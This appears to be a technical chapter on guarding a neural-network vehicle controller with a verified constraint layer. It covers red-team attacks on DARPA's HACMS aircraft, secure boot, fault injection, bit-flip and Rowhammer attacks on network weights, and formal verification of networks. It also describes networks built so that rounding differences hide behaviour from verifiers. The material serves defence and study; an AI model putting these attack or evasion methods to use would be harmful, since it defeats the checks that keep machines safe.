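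Voting still helps against an attacker who controls only one of three processors. If the two healthy processors calculate required distances of 36.2 m and 36.6 m and the voter takes the middle value, the attacker can move the result only between those two figures. With only two processors, the attacker could make them disagree at will. Delivery vehicles that brake whenever their processors disagree would not hit anything, but a criminal could stop the whole fleet and demand a ransom.

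Using different processors, as the Boeing 777 does, makes tampering harder because an attack on one type may fail on another. But all the 777's lanes run the same source program, so a flaw in that program could expose every lane. A proof can rule out many such flaws. It can also show that an intruder who already controls the neural network's software cannot write to the constraint layer's memory.

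### Attacks on a verified helicopter

The US defence research agency DARPA tested this kind of isolation on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ended in 2017. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft had a flight-control computer and a mission computer, which handled the radio link and the camera.

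In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (2018), Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe how they rebuilt the software on a quadcopter and a helicopter. They ran the seL4 kernel on both mission computers and rewrote critical programs in Ivory, a language that prevents common memory errors. On the quadcopter, they left the camera software unverified and confined it to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. The helicopter's flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which they accepted because outsiders could reach that computer only through the mission computer.

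A red team, a group hired to test a system by attacking it, then tried to break in. Its members came from Draper Laboratory, the security company Assured Information Security and Oxford University. The table combines Cofer and colleagues' account with DARPA's case study *HACMS* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

| Target | Attackers and their access | Result |
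|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter and helicopter | Red team, working remotely | Broke into the quadcopter in several ways and the helicopter within an hour |
| Rebuilt helicopter | Red team, with six weeks, the design documents, source code and binaries | Failed to break in |
| Rebuilt helicopter, second round | Red team, with control of the camera's partition | Could not get out of the partition |
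| Rebuilt helicopter in flight | Compromised USB device; malicious camera software | Both attacks failed |
| Rebuilt quadcopter at the DEF CON hacker conference, 2021 | Conference visitors, free to do anything in the camera software | Nobody took control |

The attacks from inside the camera's partition are the most relevant to a constraint layer, because they began where a compromised neural network would be. The attackers also knew the design, so the result did not depend on secrecy. The DEF CON challenge is weaker evidence, because the magazine does not say how many hackers took part or how many hours they spent, and the organisers had disabled the quadcopter so that it could not fly.

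DARPA stresses that it was willing to risk two test pilots' lives during the in-flight attacks. The risk was smaller than that suggests because the helicopter carries a safety pilot who can switch off the autonomous functions, as Cofer and colleagues mention.

DARPA also states that nobody has yet hacked the system. But the red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), lists vulnerabilities that remained across the programme's vehicles, though it credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". The red team got an aircraft to leave its permitted area. It also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the vehicle's software relied on a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

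The braking layer could fail in the same way. If it assumed a deceleration of 6 m/s² and the brakes delivered only 4 m/s², a vehicle that began braking from 20 m/s when it was 33.3 m from an obstacle would hit it at about 11.5 m/s. An attacker who knew this could cause a crash without breaking into the layer, by making the network drive fast towards a wall so that the layer intervened too late.

These findings are compatible with the builders' success. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team as finding no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components. The remaining attacks exploited gaps in specifications, weaknesses in communications, and tools that gave less protection than their users expected. The programme had also excluded some attacks from the start. The builders assumed that any command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to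 crash the aircraft, and that nobody could stop an enemy from jamming a radio link. A constraint layer can protect better against the misuse of a stolen password, because it checks commands regardless of who sends them.

### Secure boot and signed updates

A proof about the braking layer's firmware does not apply to different firmware that somebody has installed in its place. Secure boot, the usual defence, relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer signs the firmware with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If one bit of the firmware has changed, the check fails.

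*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) explains the startup sequence. The processor first runs a small program in read-only memory. This program checks the signature on the next program with a public key that the manufacturer has stored permanently in the chip, and runs it only if the signature is valid. The second program checks the third in the same way, and so on. Updates go through the same check. The device also has to refuse firmware below a minimum version, or an attacker could install an old release with a valid signature and a known flaw.

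Secure boot checks firmware only at start-up, so it doesn't detect changes an intruder later makes to the program in memory. A valid signature also shows only who approved the firmware, so a signature check would not have stopped version L104 of the Airbus A320's flight-control software, which was a genuine update.

Many manufacturers use a separate chip, or a separate part of one, to check signatures and guard keys. This is called a root of trust, and OpenTitan is an open-source design for such a chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks now contain it and that Google planned to use it in its data centres later in the year. The chip supports signatures meant to withstand future quantum computers. It also lets a buyer take ownership of it and then approve updates without the maker's co-signature. A delivery company could use this to prevent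 anyone else, including the vehicle's manufacturer, from changing the braking layer's firmware.

The first program in the chain and the chip's circuits must be correct when the chip leaves the factory, because nobody can change them afterwards. Google runs more than 40,000 tests on OpenTitan every night, covering over 90 per cent of the design. MacDonald and colleagues still found eight new security-relevant bugs with AI agents, three in the firmware that runs after the read-only program and five in the hardware design. The two scans together cost less than $200.

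OpenTitan's maintainers confirmed all eight bugs. MacDonald and colleagues count a missing safeguard as a security-relevant bug even if an attacker would need another capability to exploit it. They did not attack any chips in use, but attackers can also afford $200.

### Faults that attackers cause

An attacker with physical access to a chip may not need a bug in its firmware. *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues, 2024) describes fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip's clock or power supply, or aims a laser or an electromagnetic pulse at it, to make the processor compute something wrong at a chosen moment. Earlier researchers have used this technique to bypass secure boot. Every proof about firmware assumes that the processor executes instructions correctly, and fault injection breaks that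 assumption.

OpenTitan has defences in both software and hardware. Ordinary programs store "true" and "false" as 1 and 0, so flipping one bit turns a rejected signature into an accepted one. OpenTitan's firmware instead uses 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits. It also immediately repeats important checks. The hardware stores extra check bits with data in memory and registers to reveal flipped bits.

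The defence that takes up the most chip area is a second processor core in lockstep. Both cores execute the same program, and a circuit compares their outputs and raises an alarm if they differ. The second core runs two clock cycles behind the first, so one pulse that hits both cores disturbs them at different points in the program. Lockstep more than doubles the processor's area, according to *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023). Two cores can't correct a fault by majority vote, as three can, but stopping is usually better for a security chip than continuing with a result that may have been manipulated.

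Tollec and colleagues set out to prove that these defences work in a development version of OpenTitan's processor. They compared two hypothetical runs of the circuit, one undisturbed and one in which an attacker has flipped a bit. They divided the processor's registers into groups and proved that if the runs differ in only one group at the start of a clock cycle, they still differ in at most one group at the end, unless the alarm has gone off. By induction, this holds for any program, however long it runs. The main core is one group and the second core another, so a fault can spread through all of one core but cannot reach the other without triggering the alarm. They also proved that a difference within one group cannot corrupt the processor's output without triggering the alarm.

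The first attempts failed and revealed two weaknesses. A single bit, meant to silence the alarm briefly after a restart, could switch off the comparison altogether. The cores also shared one set of registers, whose circuits had 172 places where one fault could deliver the wrong value to both cores. The cores would then agree on the wrong result, which is a common-cause failure. In simulations, such a fault let an attacker get past six of eight versions of a PIN-checking program, which was not part of OpenTitan.

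OpenTitan's own signature check withstood the same faults because its software defences caught them. None of 122,048 simulated faults made the processor start malicious firmware within the time allowed. Tollec and colleagues also designed a new circuit for reading the registers and proved that it detects any single flipped bit. OpenTitan has adopted the circuit.

The theorem covers one fault, and two well-aimed faults can defeat the design, for example by hitting both cores or one core and the alarm. *SYNFI* (2022) had already described a case in which an attacker who had changed an instruction address in the main core could suppress the alarm with one more fault. Real disturbances can also flip several bits at once. Laboratory tests are therefore still necessary, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes laser and electromagnetic-pulse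 attacks on finished chips. It gives no results for individual attacks, so outsiders can't tell how much effort a successful one would take.

### A guard that the controller cannot reach

Root-of-trust chips check which software runs, but not whether a command is safe. Lerner (2015), in *Trustworthy Embedded Computing for Cyber-Physical Control*, applied similar principles to a constraint layer called TAIGA. It is a digital version of a mechanical interlock, such as the catch that keeps a washing machine shut while it spins. TAIGA sits between the controller's processor and everything the processor communicates with. It is a circuit with its own resources, so malicious software on the processor cannot rewrite it.

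Lerner tried this on a small commercial robot that moved cargo between two stations to simulate handling hazardous goods. The controller ran Linux on one circuit board and accepted commands and new code over a network. The guard was on a second board, connected to the first only by a pair of queues for 32-bit messages. It checked each command against fixed limits, then against limits that depended on what the robot was doing. One rule kept a motor position between 500 and 750 while the robot held its cargo and between 1,200 and 2,500 after the robot dropped it. If a command broke a rule, or an essential command such as "stop" did not arrive in time, a simple backup controller took over and returned the cargo to where it came from.

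Lerner wrote the rules in C and checked them with an automatic prover. For the rule about the motor position, the prover showed that the guard accepts every permitted position and rejects all others. This specification is stronger than the braking layer's, which a program could satisfy by blocking everything. Another tool turned the C code into a circuit. Each check takes at most seven clock cycles, or 47 nanoseconds, and the link between the boards adds at most 1.4 microseconds. A vehicle at 20 m/s moves about 0.03 mm in the combined time. When Lerner injected malicious commands during a run, the guard blocked them all.

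The proof is about the C code, so anyone who relies on it must also trust the tool that made the circuit and the software that signals to the guard whether the robot is holding its cargo. In this experiment, that software ran on an operating system on the guard's own board, and Lerner had not proved the software correct.

Machines wear and their tasks change, so TAIGA accepts new values for some parameters, such as the limits in its rules. Each update must be authenticated, and each new value must lie within a fixed range. Lerner used a separate analysis tool, which calculates the range of values each variable in a program can take, to confirm that no update can move a parameter outside its fixed range. Nobody can change the rules themselves without physical access to the circuit.

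This limits but does not eliminate the damage from a stolen key. Suppose the braking layer accepts any value from 3 to 6 m/s² for the brakes' maximum deceleration. On a wet road where the true maximum is 4, a thief with the key could enter 6 and recreate the crash from the HACMS example. With an upper limit of 4, no update could cause that crash, but the vehicle would have to brake earlier on dry roads too. Correcting a mistake in the fixed rules would also require someone to visit every vehicle.

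### Flipped bits in a neural network

Attackers can also damage a neural network without replacing it. Rakin, He and Fan showed in *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019) that flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An engineer who tested the network only with random bit flips would conclude that it tolerates faults well.

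Some bits matter so much because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. Flipping the highest of these bits turns a weight of 0.05 into about 3,277, which can outweigh everything else the network calculates.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar carried out such an attack on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. Their program used Rowhammer, in which very frequent access to some memory cells disturbs their neighbours, to flip bits in another user's neural network on the same card. A single flipped bit reduced a network's accuracy from about 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The card's error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, but turning it on slows the card by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of its memory.

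Rowhammer lets an attacker cause physical faults in memory just by running a program. Isolation proofs assume that writing to one part of memory leaves the rest unchanged, and Rowhammer violates that assumption. Heiser lists it among the kinds of hardware misbehaviour for which "all bets are off" even with seL4. If the braking layer shared memory chips with the network, an attack on the network might also change the layer.

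A constraint layer with its own processor and memory would still enforce its constraint under this attack. The braking rule uses nothing from inside the network, so as long as the rule's distance readings and its figures for the motor and brakes are right, it works equally well whether the network is 80 per cent or 0.1 per cent accurate. The vehicle would probably stop and start until somebody took it out of service. The protection is lost if the layer gets its obstacle distances from another network on the damaged graphics chip. The layer also doesn't prevent harm that its constraint doesn't cover, such as parking on a level crossing.

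### Which attackers each measure stops

| Measure | Remote software attack | Malicious update | Physical access | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved isolation | Keeps a compromised controller away from the layer | No protection | No protection | Contains a bad program, but not a bad processor |
| Secure boot and signed updates | Prevents lasting changes to firmware | Blocks unsigned and outdated versions | Detects replaced firmware | No protection if the supplier signs it |
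| Three identical processors with a voter | Little protection | No protection | Masks an attack on one processor | No protection |
| Lockstep cores and related defences | No protection against software flaws | No protection | Detect single faults | No protection |
| TAIGA's separate guard | Blocks unsafe commands | Blocks new rules and limits new parameters | Outside its scope | Contains a bad controller, but not a bad guard |

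The braking layer would need several of these defenses together. Isolation or a separate guard keeps out network intruders, and signatures protect the layer's firmware. Lockstep cores are worthwhile if strangers can reach the vehicle while it is parked. There is little point in protecting the chip much better than the brakes, since someone with unlimited time alone with the vehicle could cut the brake lines.

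Supply-chain attacks are the hardest to stop because the malicious part arrives with the supplier's real approval. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds inserted malicious code into an update before the company signed it, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Proofs can help if the customer repeats them. seL4 has a proof about its compiled code on some processors, so a customer using one of them can check the delivered program against the specification without trusting whoever compiled it.

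No comparable check exists for the chip itself. Buyers can read OpenTitan's open design, but they can't easily tell whether the chip they receive matches it. They can buy processors from three makers and have them vote, as the 777's computers do, so that a dishonest maker would control only one of the three votes.

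## Can the learned controller itself be proved safe?

A constraint layer is useful because it requires no proof about the neural network it guards. But a trained network is a fixed calculation, so if the network is small, a computer can often prove or disprove a precise statement about it. If the delivery vehicle's network provably brakes in time by itself, the braking layer will rarely have to intervene.

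### Proving a limit on a two-neuron network

A proof about a neural network covers every input in a region. It establishes that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where f is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. For the delivery vehicle, X might contain all the combinations of distance and speed that call for braking, and Y all the commands that brake hard enough.

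Suppose a tiny network sets the vehicle's acceleration. Its only input, x, is the target speed minus the current speed, which lies between −2 and 2 m/s. It has two neurons,

n₁ = max(0, x) and n₂ = max(0, x − 1),

and its output is the acceleration u = n₁ − n₂, in m/s². The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The vehicle carries fragile cargo, so its owner wants a proof that u never exceeds 1.2.

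Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, computes the lowest and highest value of each neuron in turn. Here n₁ lies between 0 and 2, and n₂ between 0 and 1. The largest n₁ minus the smallest n₂ is 2, so the method proves only that u is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same x. n₁ is 2 only when x is 2, and n₂ is then 1, not 0.

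Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by bounding each neuron's output between straight lines. For x between −2 and 2, n₁ is at most x/2 + 1 and n₂ is at least x/2 − 1/2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and gives u ≤ 1.5, which is tighter but still above 1.2.

The program can now split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or less, both neurons output zero, and so does the network. If x is zero or more, n₁ equals x and n₂ is at least x − 1, so u is at most 1. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof. Splitting repeatedly in this way, and discarding each case as soon as its bounds are good enough, is called branch and bound.

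Each split fixes whether one neuron is on or off, so a network with n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds usually eliminate nearly all of these cases, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester made a set of test networks out of logic puzzles that shows why. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which nobody has managed to do in decades of trying.

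### From ACAS Xu to networks with millions of parameters

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system's engineers modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and compressed the resulting advice into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

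In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checking ten properties, some of them on all 45 networks, makes 186 problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs have now solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem. The property holds in 139 problems. In the other 47, the programs found an input that violates it, although a violation does not necessarily lead to a collision.

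The first competition, in 2020, used only ACAS Xu and networks that classify small images, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). In 2026 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics chip. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92 per cent with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

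The overall rate is inflated because about a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The winner's results varied widely by type of network.

| Network | Parameters | Property proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
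| Distance to a vehicle ahead, from generated images | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. In some of the VGGNet16 problems only one pixel may change, while in the vision-transformer problems every colour value in the image may change by one step out of 255. Like these, most properties of image networks require the network to give one photograph the same label after any sufficiently small change to its pixels. A proof of such a property does not cover any other photograph, or the effect of rain on the lens. Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, not pixels. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists the limited range of properties that people can express as one of the field's main problems.

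The distance-estimating networks in the table show one way round this. A second network, placed in front, generates a camera image from a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The property can then require the estimate to be close to a given distance whenever the generated vehicle is about that far away. More than half of these properties were false. Where one holds, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so an engineer must also argue that real roads look like those images.

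Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. False proofs are harder to catch than invalid counterexamples. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the designers of that test had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The verifier is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Isabelle do.

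### From one decision to a control loop

Each of these properties concerns a single decision, but in a control loop, each command changes the plant's state and therefore the network's next input. When Mehmood and colleagues used networks derived from ACAS Xu to steer three simulated F-16s, two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't rule this out because none of them describes what happens to aircraft that keep following the advice.

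Reachability analysis accounts for the loop. A program starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could give in them. It then bounds the states the plant could pass through during one control period, and repeats the process from those it could reach at the end. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the time covered.

The bounds can quickly become useless. Suppose a network steers the vehicle towards the middle of its lane and halves its error at each step. A vehicle that starts up to 1 m off centre is at most 0.5 m off after one step. But a program that treats the error and the correction as unrelated intervals must allow for a half-metre correction in the wrong direction, so its bound grows to 1.5 m. After 50 steps, the bound is more than 600,000 km. Practical tools avoid this by keeping formulas that relate each set to the starting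 state, much as linear bounds did for the two neurons.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four such tools and the 12 control problems on which their developers compared them. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons drives a car following another that suddenly slows down. The tools have to show that the gap stays above 10 m plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. The proof covers 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions, and rear-car starting speeds of 30 to 30.2 m/s.

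These networks are tiny compared with VGGNet16, and the sets of starting states are narrow. Sasaki and colleagues still regard reasoning about networks inside control loops as a key challenge. One of the four tools, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, so its results leave out the delay between decisions, which the braking rule had to allow for.

### Learned certificates

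A safety proof that covers five seconds does not apply after that. A barrier certificate has no time limit, because it shows that the plant can never leave the region where a function h is non-negative. An engineer can write h by hand for braking, but for more complicated plants, researchers train a second neural network to serve as h, often together with the controller.

A verifier must check the trained function before it counts as a certificate. The verifier searches for a state where h breaks one of its conditions, for example by being non-negative at an unsafe state or by falling too fast near the edge. Any such state goes into the training data, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no more or time runs out. Researchers train Lyapunov functions the same way. These functions decrease over time, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, and prove that a plant settles at a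 chosen point.

In VNN-COMP, three programs settled all 12 problems about learned safety certificates for plants with two to six state variables. Half of the certificates were invalid. Another 80 problems concerned a Lyapunov function for a drone's controller, and only two programs proved any of them. The designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation.

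The work of checking a certificate across all possible states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a satellite with three position and three velocity coordinates needs a grid of 10¹² points. But a single flight passes through only a small part of this space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore check the certificate during operation, only in the region the satellite could reach soon.

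At each step, the monitor uses the limits on the satellite's thrust to calculate that region. If the region contains an unsafe state, the monitor finds the edge of the certified set, where h is zero, and checks the certificate's conditions there. This is fast because a ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons are on, so the check consists of many small sets of linear inequalities. If the check fails, a backup can take over. The monitor's look-ahead must equal the time the backup needs plus two observation intervals. For the delivery vehicle, which takes 3.3 seconds to stop from 20 m/s and checks ten times a second, that would be about 3.5 seconds.

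Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. A complete check took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, but had not finished after two hours for one with eight layers of 16. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. For the larger certificate, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

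An alarm means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, whether or not it is heading there. The guarantee also requires every check to finish in time, so an average of 16 milliseconds is encouraging but not enough. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks take longer near the edge of the certified set and that a backup may then act too late. Their monitor also relies on a model of the satellite's motion. It may be more useful to engineers in simulation before launch, where a failed certificate leads only to another round of training.

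### Rounding and the network that actually runs

Most of these proofs assume the network computes with exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 as 0, because it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 4. Graphics chips divide long sums among many small processors and may not combine the parts in the same order each time.

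*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding could lead two verifiers to false conclusions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can be right about the ideal network and wrong about the one that runs. They also built networks that exploit this difference. One read handwritten digits with 98 per cent accuracy at one numerical precision and 0.1 per cent at another. Others changed their behaviour when they ran on a different type of chip or processed a different number of images at once. They tested eight verifiers, and each missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of four networks, though one of the four never misbehaved on any machine they tried.

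It took deliberate effort to make rounding matter this much. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, which matters mainly when the output is close to a limit. The two-neuron network's acceleration never exceeds 1 and the limit is 1.2, so it has far more margin than it needs. The finding is more serious for a company that buys its network from a supplier, because the supplier could hide a behaviour that the buyer's verifier would not detect.

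*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this difference the implementation gap. Szász and colleagues don't offer a finished solution, but they think any solution will have to assume a lot about the machine. If the vehicle's chip always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding gives bounds that hold for the real network. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small step. Its rounding errors have a known limit, and the order of addition doesn't matter unless a number overflows, as the squared speed did in the 16-bit braking program.

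The VNN-COMP organisers have partly solved the problem. Since 2026, they have let a counterexample overrule another program's proof only if it works when they run the network themselves in one fixed software environment. They concede that a different environment could still give a different answer very close to a limit.

### What a proof about the network adds to the layer

A proof that the network brakes early enough would mean fewer emergency stops for the delivery vehicle, and would let its designers justify some assumptions they would otherwise take on trust. Nesti and colleagues, for example, gave their rover less room at the sides because its network never commanded more than 1 m/s. A proof could have established that limit for every input, though it would not have covered their simulated attack.

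The proof also provides a second argument for safety. If the braking layer's processor fails and lets every command through, a network proved to brake in time will still stop the vehicle. But the two arguments are not independent. If the network and the layer rely on the same distance sensor and on brakes that deliver 6 m/s², a dirty sensor or a wet road can make both fail.

Such a proof holds only for the exact weights the verifier checked. It no longer applies if somebody retrains the network or rounds its weights to fit a smaller chip, or if a flipped bit changes one of them. Before each start, the vehicle can compare a cryptographic hash of its weights with the hash of the verified version. This check would catch all three changes, but not a bit that flips later. None of these changes affects the braking layer's guarantee.

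For the largest networks, engineers may be able to verify only the layer and not the network itself. Robots increasingly use models that combine vision, language and action. Zheng and colleagues see severe obstacles to verifying these models directly, because they are so large and because nobody can fully specify what they should do. They recommend putting such a model behind an explicit interface and concentrating the proofs on smaller components whose correct behaviour can be specified.

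## What if the sensors or the physical model are wrong?

Suppose rain has made the road slippery, and the delivery vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s². The braking layer's proved firmware still assumes 6. At 20 m/s, it lets the network carry on as long as the obstacle is at least 36.4 m away, but the vehicle now needs 53.5 m. In the worst case, the obstacle is exactly 36.4 m away at one check and the network then accelerates. At the next check the layer brakes with full force, from 20.3 m/s and with 34.3 m left, and the vehicle hits the obstacle at

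√(20.3² − 2 × 4 × 34.3) ≈ 11.7 m/s,

or 42 km/h. Every line of the firmware behaved as proved, and three flawless processors would have agreed on every decision. The proof shows that the vehicle stops in time if its brakes deliver 6 m/s², and on this road they did not.

### Margins and their price

The usual remedy is to use the worst plausible value of each quantity in the rule. The table shows how this changes the required distance at a measured speed of 20 m/s.

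| What the rule allows for | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Dry, level road and perfect sensors | 36.4 m |
| Errors of up to 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed | 38.6 m |
| Readings up to 0.1 s old | 39.4 m |
| A 5 per cent downhill slope | 39.7 m |
| Brakes that deliver only 4 m/s² | 53.5 m |
| All of these together | 68.9 m |

Most of the sensor margin comes from the speed reading. A 0.5 m error in distance adds 0.5 m to the margin, while a 0.5 m/s error in speed adds nearly 1.8 m. The margins also compound, because weak brakes take longer to remove any extra speed.

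Following the rule for wet roads limits a vehicle with 36.4 m of clear road ahead to 16.4 m/s, even in dry weather.

Wan and colleagues put the method in a general form. From the sensor readings, the layer works out a set of states the plant could be in, and it permits a command only if that command is safe in all of them. The probability of ever violating the constraint during a run is then at most

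Γ + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state is outside the set at any time during the run. The other term, η, is the risk left over from the design stage, for example that the backup does not work as certified.

Γ is easy to underestimate. If a layer tracks 13 quantities and each has a 95 per cent interval, the intervals are all correct only 51 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. The chance of an error also accumulates over time. A layer that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so an error probability of one in a million per check could mean a 3.6 per cent chance of an error every hour.

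Wan and colleagues also require the bound on sensor error to hold whichever controller is driving. A sensor may be less accurate with a new network than it was in tests with the old one, because the new network takes the vehicle to places where the sensor performs badly. Their claim that a new network needs no new safety argument therefore depends on error bounds that come from the sensor itself, not from one network's test drives.

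### Telling a wet road from a dry one

Engineers could avoid permanent margins if the layer could detect when the physical model no longer matched reality. A ModelPlex monitor would detect the mismatch only after braking had begun, when the vehicle would already be 17 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

Learning from earlier stops helps. If the vehicle brakes hard at a junction and slows at only 4 m/s², the layer can assume a maximum of 4 m/s² from then on. Gentle stops provide much less information, because wet and dry roads both allow braking at 2 m/s².

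Wan and colleagues proved a limit on what any such monitor can achieve. Suppose the obstacle is 40 m away and the network wants to hold its speed at 20 m/s for one more period. This is safe on a dry road but not on a wet one. Let α be the probability that the layer permits the command on a wet road, and β the probability that it blocks the command on a dry one. Let δ measure how well the layer's observations distinguish the two roads, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the layer can always tell them apart. (Formally, δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that any event has on the two roads.) Then

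α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In the proof, the layer permits the command on a wet road with probability α. Its observations on a dry road differ from those on a wet road by at most δ, so it permits the command on a dry road with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β by definition, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

If the vehicle has not braked since the rain began and has no other evidence about the road, δ is close to zero. A layer that makes the dangerous mistake at most 1 per cent of the time must then block the harmless command about 99 per cent of the time. A road-surface sensor that raised δ to 0.9 would reduce that figure to 9 per cent. Better software cannot get below this limit, because it applies to every rule for turning observations into decisions.

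Designers can still make the vehicle safe without resolving the uncertainty. They can keep it off wet roads, permit only commands that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to a backup that works on both. Otherwise, they have to gather better evidence, for instance by having the vehicle brake hard briefly on an empty stretch of road.

### When the distance comes from a neural network

So far we have assumed that the distance sensor's errors are small and have known limits. If a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, nobody can state such a limit with confidence, and the constraint layer will act on the network's mistakes. If the network overestimated every distance by half, the braking layer would not brake until the obstacle was 24 m away. Even on a dry road, the vehicle could then hit it at about 12 m/s. If the network misses the obstacle, the layer never brakes.

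Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) report in *Synergistic Redundancy* that they had surveyed the fatal collisions involving automated driving, and that investigators had established or suspected a missed obstacle in every one. Their remedy uses a conventional program that can detect an obstacle from laser measurements alone, since a vehicle does not need to know what an obstacle is to stop for it.

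They used an existing geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering and worked out when it is certain to detect an obstacle. For the laser scanner in their simulator, it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x, both in metres, if

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034.

The back of a saloon car, assumed to be 0.75 m high, is therefore certain to show up within 21.2 m. With braking at 7.5 m/s², a safety margin of 10 cm and a computing delay of 0.01 s, a car can stop within that distance from any speed up to 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h.

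At 20 m/s on a dry road, the delivery vehicle would need this scanner to detect obstacles 36.4 m away. At that distance, the guarantee covers only obstacles at least 1.31 m tall. On the wet road, the minimum rises to 1.95 m, which is taller than most adults. The scanner may detect smaller obstacles, but nobody has proved that it will.

Fog shortens the scanner's range, so Bansal and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for reducing speed. The range is inversely proportional to how strongly the air weakens the beam, and the safe speed is proportional to the square root of the range. Dense fog weakens the beam about a hundred times as much as clear air does, so the car should drive at a tenth of its normal limit. In haze, it should drive at about a third of that limit. An icy road would require a further reduction.

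They tested the layer in a simulator with Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The car approached a stationary vehicle from ten distances at eight speeds, ten times each, for a total of 800 runs per version of the system. In one version, they made the layer treat the obstacle as one that Apollo had missed. At speeds below 17.7 m/s, the layer did as well as a car that braked fully from the first moment. Above that speed, it sometimes prevented a collision but could not guarantee it.

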